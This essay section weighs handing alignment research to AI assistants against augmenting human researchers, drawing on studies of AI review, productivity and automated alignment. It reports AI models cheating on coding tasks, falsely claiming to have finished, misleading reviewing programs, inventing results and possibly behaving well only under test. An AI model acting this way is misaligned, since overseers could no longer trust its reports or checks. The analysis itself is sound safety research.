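People reviewed more work in total, but the amount that no person reviewed grew ninefold. Automated reviewers covered much of it, and the share of changes that programmers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that the reversal rate could miss defects and code that is hard to maintain. The company measured output by the number of approved pull requests, which reflected the gain in output but not the thinner review. A laboratory that counted completed safety experiments could likewise overlook a decline in how thoroughly they were checked.

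Augmented reviewers who worked twice as fast could have handled the extra load at this company, but they would fall behind again if output kept doubling.

AI reviewers can also notice things that people miss. Some of the best evidence comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. The study found that about 82 per cent of the criticisms raised only by AI were correct. But pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for pairs of people and 5.1 per cent for a person and an AI. A person and an AI therefore offer nearly as much variety as two people, while a second AI reviewer adds less. If AI reviewers also overlook the same flaws, a laboratory could collect dozens of favourable AI reviews and learn little more than from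 the first.

Researchers who have received AI reviews seem to regard them as a supplement to human ones. In a trial at the AI conference AAAI-26, 53.9 per cent of the people surveyed found the AI reviews useful, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). But 49.4 per cent thought the AI had missed points that a person would probably have caught, and only 13.8 per cent said the reviews had changed their evaluation of a paper.

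### Misjudging how much AI helps

People can work with an assistant for months without learning how much it helps them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 programmers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether to allow AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24 per cent, and afterwards thought it had shortened them by 20 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed.

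The finding of a slowdown is probably out of date. In a second experiment with 57 developers, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18 per cent for developers who had also been in the first experiment and by 4 per cent for newcomers. The uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. METR thinks the real benefit was larger, because between 30 and 50 per cent of developers withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. A participant in the first experiment described doing the same in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*.

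The second experiment does not show that developers have become better at judging the benefit. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. People may be using AI for tasks that are quick to finish but not very important.

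METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR's best guess is that its staff knew about the earlier mistake and corrected for it, although they may have overcorrected or may do different work. If that guess is right, learning about a particular error improved their calibration without making them more intelligent, as training did in the experiments on bias.

People can also underestimate AI. Before seeing the results of Kirgis's experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on engineering problems, but they rarely did. The impressions of a laboratory's staff may therefore be a poor guide to how much safety work to delegate. Becker's team could expose the programmers' error by comparing how long tasks took with and without AI, but nobody has an equally simple way to find out whether an assistant has made a safety argument more reliable.

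### The case for handing safety research to AI

Some researchers want AI to take over much of the work of alignment. In a 2022 essay, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued that people could build an AI that is about as good as they are at alignment research and aligned well enough to be trusted with it, then use it to help align more capable systems. People would then not have to solve alignment for superintelligence themselves. He thought this was feasible partly because judging research is usually easier than producing it. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to build such an AI and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, but disbanded it the following year.

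Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) suggested automating experiments first, because their results are easier to check. AI could then help people learn how far to trust it on more theoretical questions.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe and criticize a plan of this kind in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Developers first confirm that an AI is not scheming, meaning that it is not pursuing a hidden goal. People and copies of that AI then study its successor to estimate how likely it is to be scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the successor joins the work on the next model. The hope is that each model needs to understand only a slightly more capable one, so nobody has to get from today's systems to superintelligence in one step.

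Chen and colleagues tried something close to one of these steps. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on an automated audit to 65 per cent, using around 2,400 training examples. The version Anthropic released scored 72 per cent. But the audit covered only the ten faults Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so it does not show that the resulting model was nearly as safe overall.

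Cost is another argument for delegation. Chen's agents cost about $4 an hour each to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. AI is also speeding up capability research, so a safety team that refused to use it could fall further behind.

### Whether an AI able to help would already be dangerous

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that researchers are drawn to using AI for alignment research because they doubt they can solve alignment themselves. They object that an AI able to solve the problem would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. Developers would therefore need to solve alignment before they could safely use such an AI to solve it.

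Leike's plan avoids part of this objection by using many copies of an AI no more capable than a good human researcher. But like copies of an emulated researcher, they would probably fail if alignment includes a problem too hard for present-day humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares suspect it does.

Chen's results support the more hopeful view for faults that people already know how to measure, but are weak evidence about faults that no existing test detects or that appear only in more capable systems. Chen and colleagues list unknown faults as one of the main ways their approach could fail.

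Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that delegating alignment research to AI could lead to disaster even if the AI had no hidden goals. Many questions in alignment research have no clear right answer, and human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Training an AI on human approval then leaves only the errors that people don't notice.

Suppose an AI's research contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers find all of the obvious errors but none of the subtle ones. Training then removes 90 per cent of the obvious errors. Reviewers now find 8 errors instead of 80 and may conclude that the research is ten times as reliable, although all 20 subtle errors remain. The reviewers have become more overconfident even though the AI has improved. As with an oracle, more intelligent reviewers could help by recognising some of the subtle errors.

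Combining the results of many studies can also create false confidence. Suppose ten studies seem to reduce the chance that a new model is scheming from 50 per cent to 0.1 per cent. If there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten rest on a mistaken assumption and provide no evidence, the real risk is about 5 per cent (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5), roughly 50 times the apparent risk. Human researchers also share assumptions, but copies of one AI share their training as well, and they can produce studies much faster than people can work out how the studies depend on one another.

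Today's models already give reasons for caution. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests, in which Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of attempts at impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent. The agents in Chen's study cheated less often, with a monitor identifying cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4 per cent). Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but eight had tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. None of the cheating affected the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as best. However, the monitor that confirmed each case was also Opus 4.8, so it may have missed kinds of cheating that the model does not recognise.

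### Dividing the work into parts people can check

Supporters of delegation can reply that people could divide a long safety argument into smaller claims, check each one, and combine the results. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue about whether a conclusion is correct. If one of them identifies the weakest step in the other's argument, a person may only have to judge that step. Such methods, which researchers call scalable oversight, are meant to let people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

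Dividing research into smaller parts works well when every part has a clear answer. A person can check that an experiment used the right data, a program works as documented, and the arithmetic is correct. But dividing the work does not remove the difficult judgements. To decide whether a model is safe, someone might have to judge how much they can learn about a large model from an experiment on a small one that was deliberately made deceptive. Experts could disagree about this even if it were the only question they had to consider.

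Bowkis and colleagues think dividing work into parts is still useful if people can judge each part more accurately than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research. Small errors can also add up. If an argument depends on 200 claims and a reviewer has an independent 99 per cent chance of judging each one correctly, the reviewer has only about a 13 per cent chance of making no mistakes. Debate could reduce the number of claims the reviewer has to consider, if the AI systems point to the right ones.

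Nobody has a satisfactory method for recombining the parts of a safety assessment. Unlike a mathematical proof, an assessment combines many uncertain estimates, and people can judge each one correctly but still reach the wrong overall conclusion by treating connected evidence as independent.

Researchers could test the reply without building anything dangerous. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using problems that experts can judge reliably but other people cannot. Non-experts would judge an AI's answers with help from a method such as debate, and researchers would compare their verdicts with the experts'. Another proposal is to have one team hide errors in a collection of AI-written research and a second team look for them with AI assistance. Neither experiment could show whether the methods would work when no human expert knew the answer.

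### How AI assistants compare with augmented people

The table summarises the main differences, using the earlier estimates of when augmented researchers might be available.

| | AI assistants | Augmented researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Already in use | Late 2040s at the earliest; perhaps 2060 for strong augmentation through embryos |
| Motives | The result of training that nobody fully understands | Probably similar to other people's |
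| Checking their work | Detailed records, but unfamiliar kinds of mistake | More familiar mistakes, but no record of their thoughts |
| Rivals' access | Immediate, for any system on sale | Slow, but hard to prevent |

AI research assistants are available sooner than intelligence augmentation, which is a large advantage for anyone who expects dangerous AI systems within a few years. But making these assistants more capable means building more capable AI, which is the source of the danger. Augmentation could make safety researchers more capable without directly improving the systems they study. If training new models were halted, people could keep using existing assistants while learning how to check the assistants' work.

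Yudkowsky and Soares put most weight on motives, since they regard people as "pre-aligned". They add that augmented researchers would not have to stay sane while becoming superintelligent, and would only need to be able to work out how to design a safe superintelligence. They accept, however, that people entrusted with this work might try to seize power. Developers can test an AI's behaviour thousands of times, which they can't do with a person, but a capable AI may recognise a test and behave well only during it.

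Augmented people would not completely solve the problem of checking. Bowkis and colleagues worry that a safe design for superintelligence might depend on ideas that people cannot follow. If nobody with an IQ below 190 could understand the design, ordinary regulators would have to trust those who could, much as they would have to trust an AI. But regulators have more experience of how people make mistakes and deceive one another, and they could ask augmented people from a competing institution for a second opinion. Investigators have better records of AI assistants' work than they would of augmented people's. Kirgis's team could examine everything its agents had written, and found five cases of subordinate agents inventing or misrepresenting results. The main agent had caught all five before finishing its papers.

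Rivals can get the same help from AI almost immediately. About half of the people in METR's survey regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and any laboratory could pay for agents like Chen's. In the race model, equal gains for every team leave the risk unchanged. However, a developer can keep its best assistant to itself. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited how much its Fable 5 model could help with advanced AI research. Withholding help from rivals could widen a leader's advantage, but it would reduce the risk only if the leader used that advantage to be more careful.

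Shared access may also favour capability research over safety research. Chen's agents improved whatever their tests measured, and developers usually find it easier to measure what a model can do than whether it is safe. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability. Until assistants get better at research that has no clear score, giving the same ones to every laboratory will probably speed up capability research more than safety research.
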